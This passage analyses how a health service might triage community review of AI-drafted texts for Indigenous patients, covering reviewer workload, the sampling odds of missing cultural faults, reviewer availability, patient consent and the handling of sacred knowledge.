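Suppose a health service produces 1,000 drafts a month: 700 routine texts, 250 records about patients, 45 texts for or about a people, and five that involve restricted knowledge. If each review takes 20 minutes, one community reviewer would need 333 hours to read everything, which is about two full-time jobs. Under the triage, two reviewers would each read the 45 texts, and one of them would also read 5% of the routine texts. That comes to about 42 hours between them, not counting any translations.

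The saving depends on staff sorting the drafts correctly, which takes some of the same knowledge as reviewing them. The midwife may file the placenta leaflet under routine clinical information, and the maths teacher will almost certainly file the pineapple puzzle under maths. Suppose 14 of each month's 700 routine texts have a cultural fault. A random monthly sample of 35 will miss all 14 about half the time, even if the reviewer recognises every fault they see. Over six months, the chance of finding none falls to about 1%, so the service would probably discover the problem, but by then about 80 of the 84 faulty texts would have gone out without review.

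The triage also works only if suitable reviewers exist. A city hospital may treat people from dozens of nations, and a reviewer from one of them can't approve a leaflet for the others. Khan and colleagues reject any single pan-Indigenous framework for the same reason. If no suitable reviewer is available, the hospital should keep the leaflet factual, invite families to say what they want, and not claim that anyone has found the leaflet culturally safe. Writing it without AI would not necessarily help, because a human author from outside the community might make the same mistakes.

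Asking patients to judge their own notes has a different weakness. A frightened patient may agree to whatever the nurse reads out, especially if the nurse can influence their treatment. Patients need a way to raise objections later with someone other than that nurse. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2026) quotes a similar demand from the Chiefs of Ontario, who want First Nations individuals and communities to have "avenues to object" to AI decisions that may be biased.

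The rule for sacred knowledge is the easiest to break by accident. A staff member might find a story on a public website, with nothing to show that it belongs to one family, and paste it into a chatbot for a summary. A community reviewer might recognise the story and reject the summary, but the staff member would already have sent the story to the company that runs the model.
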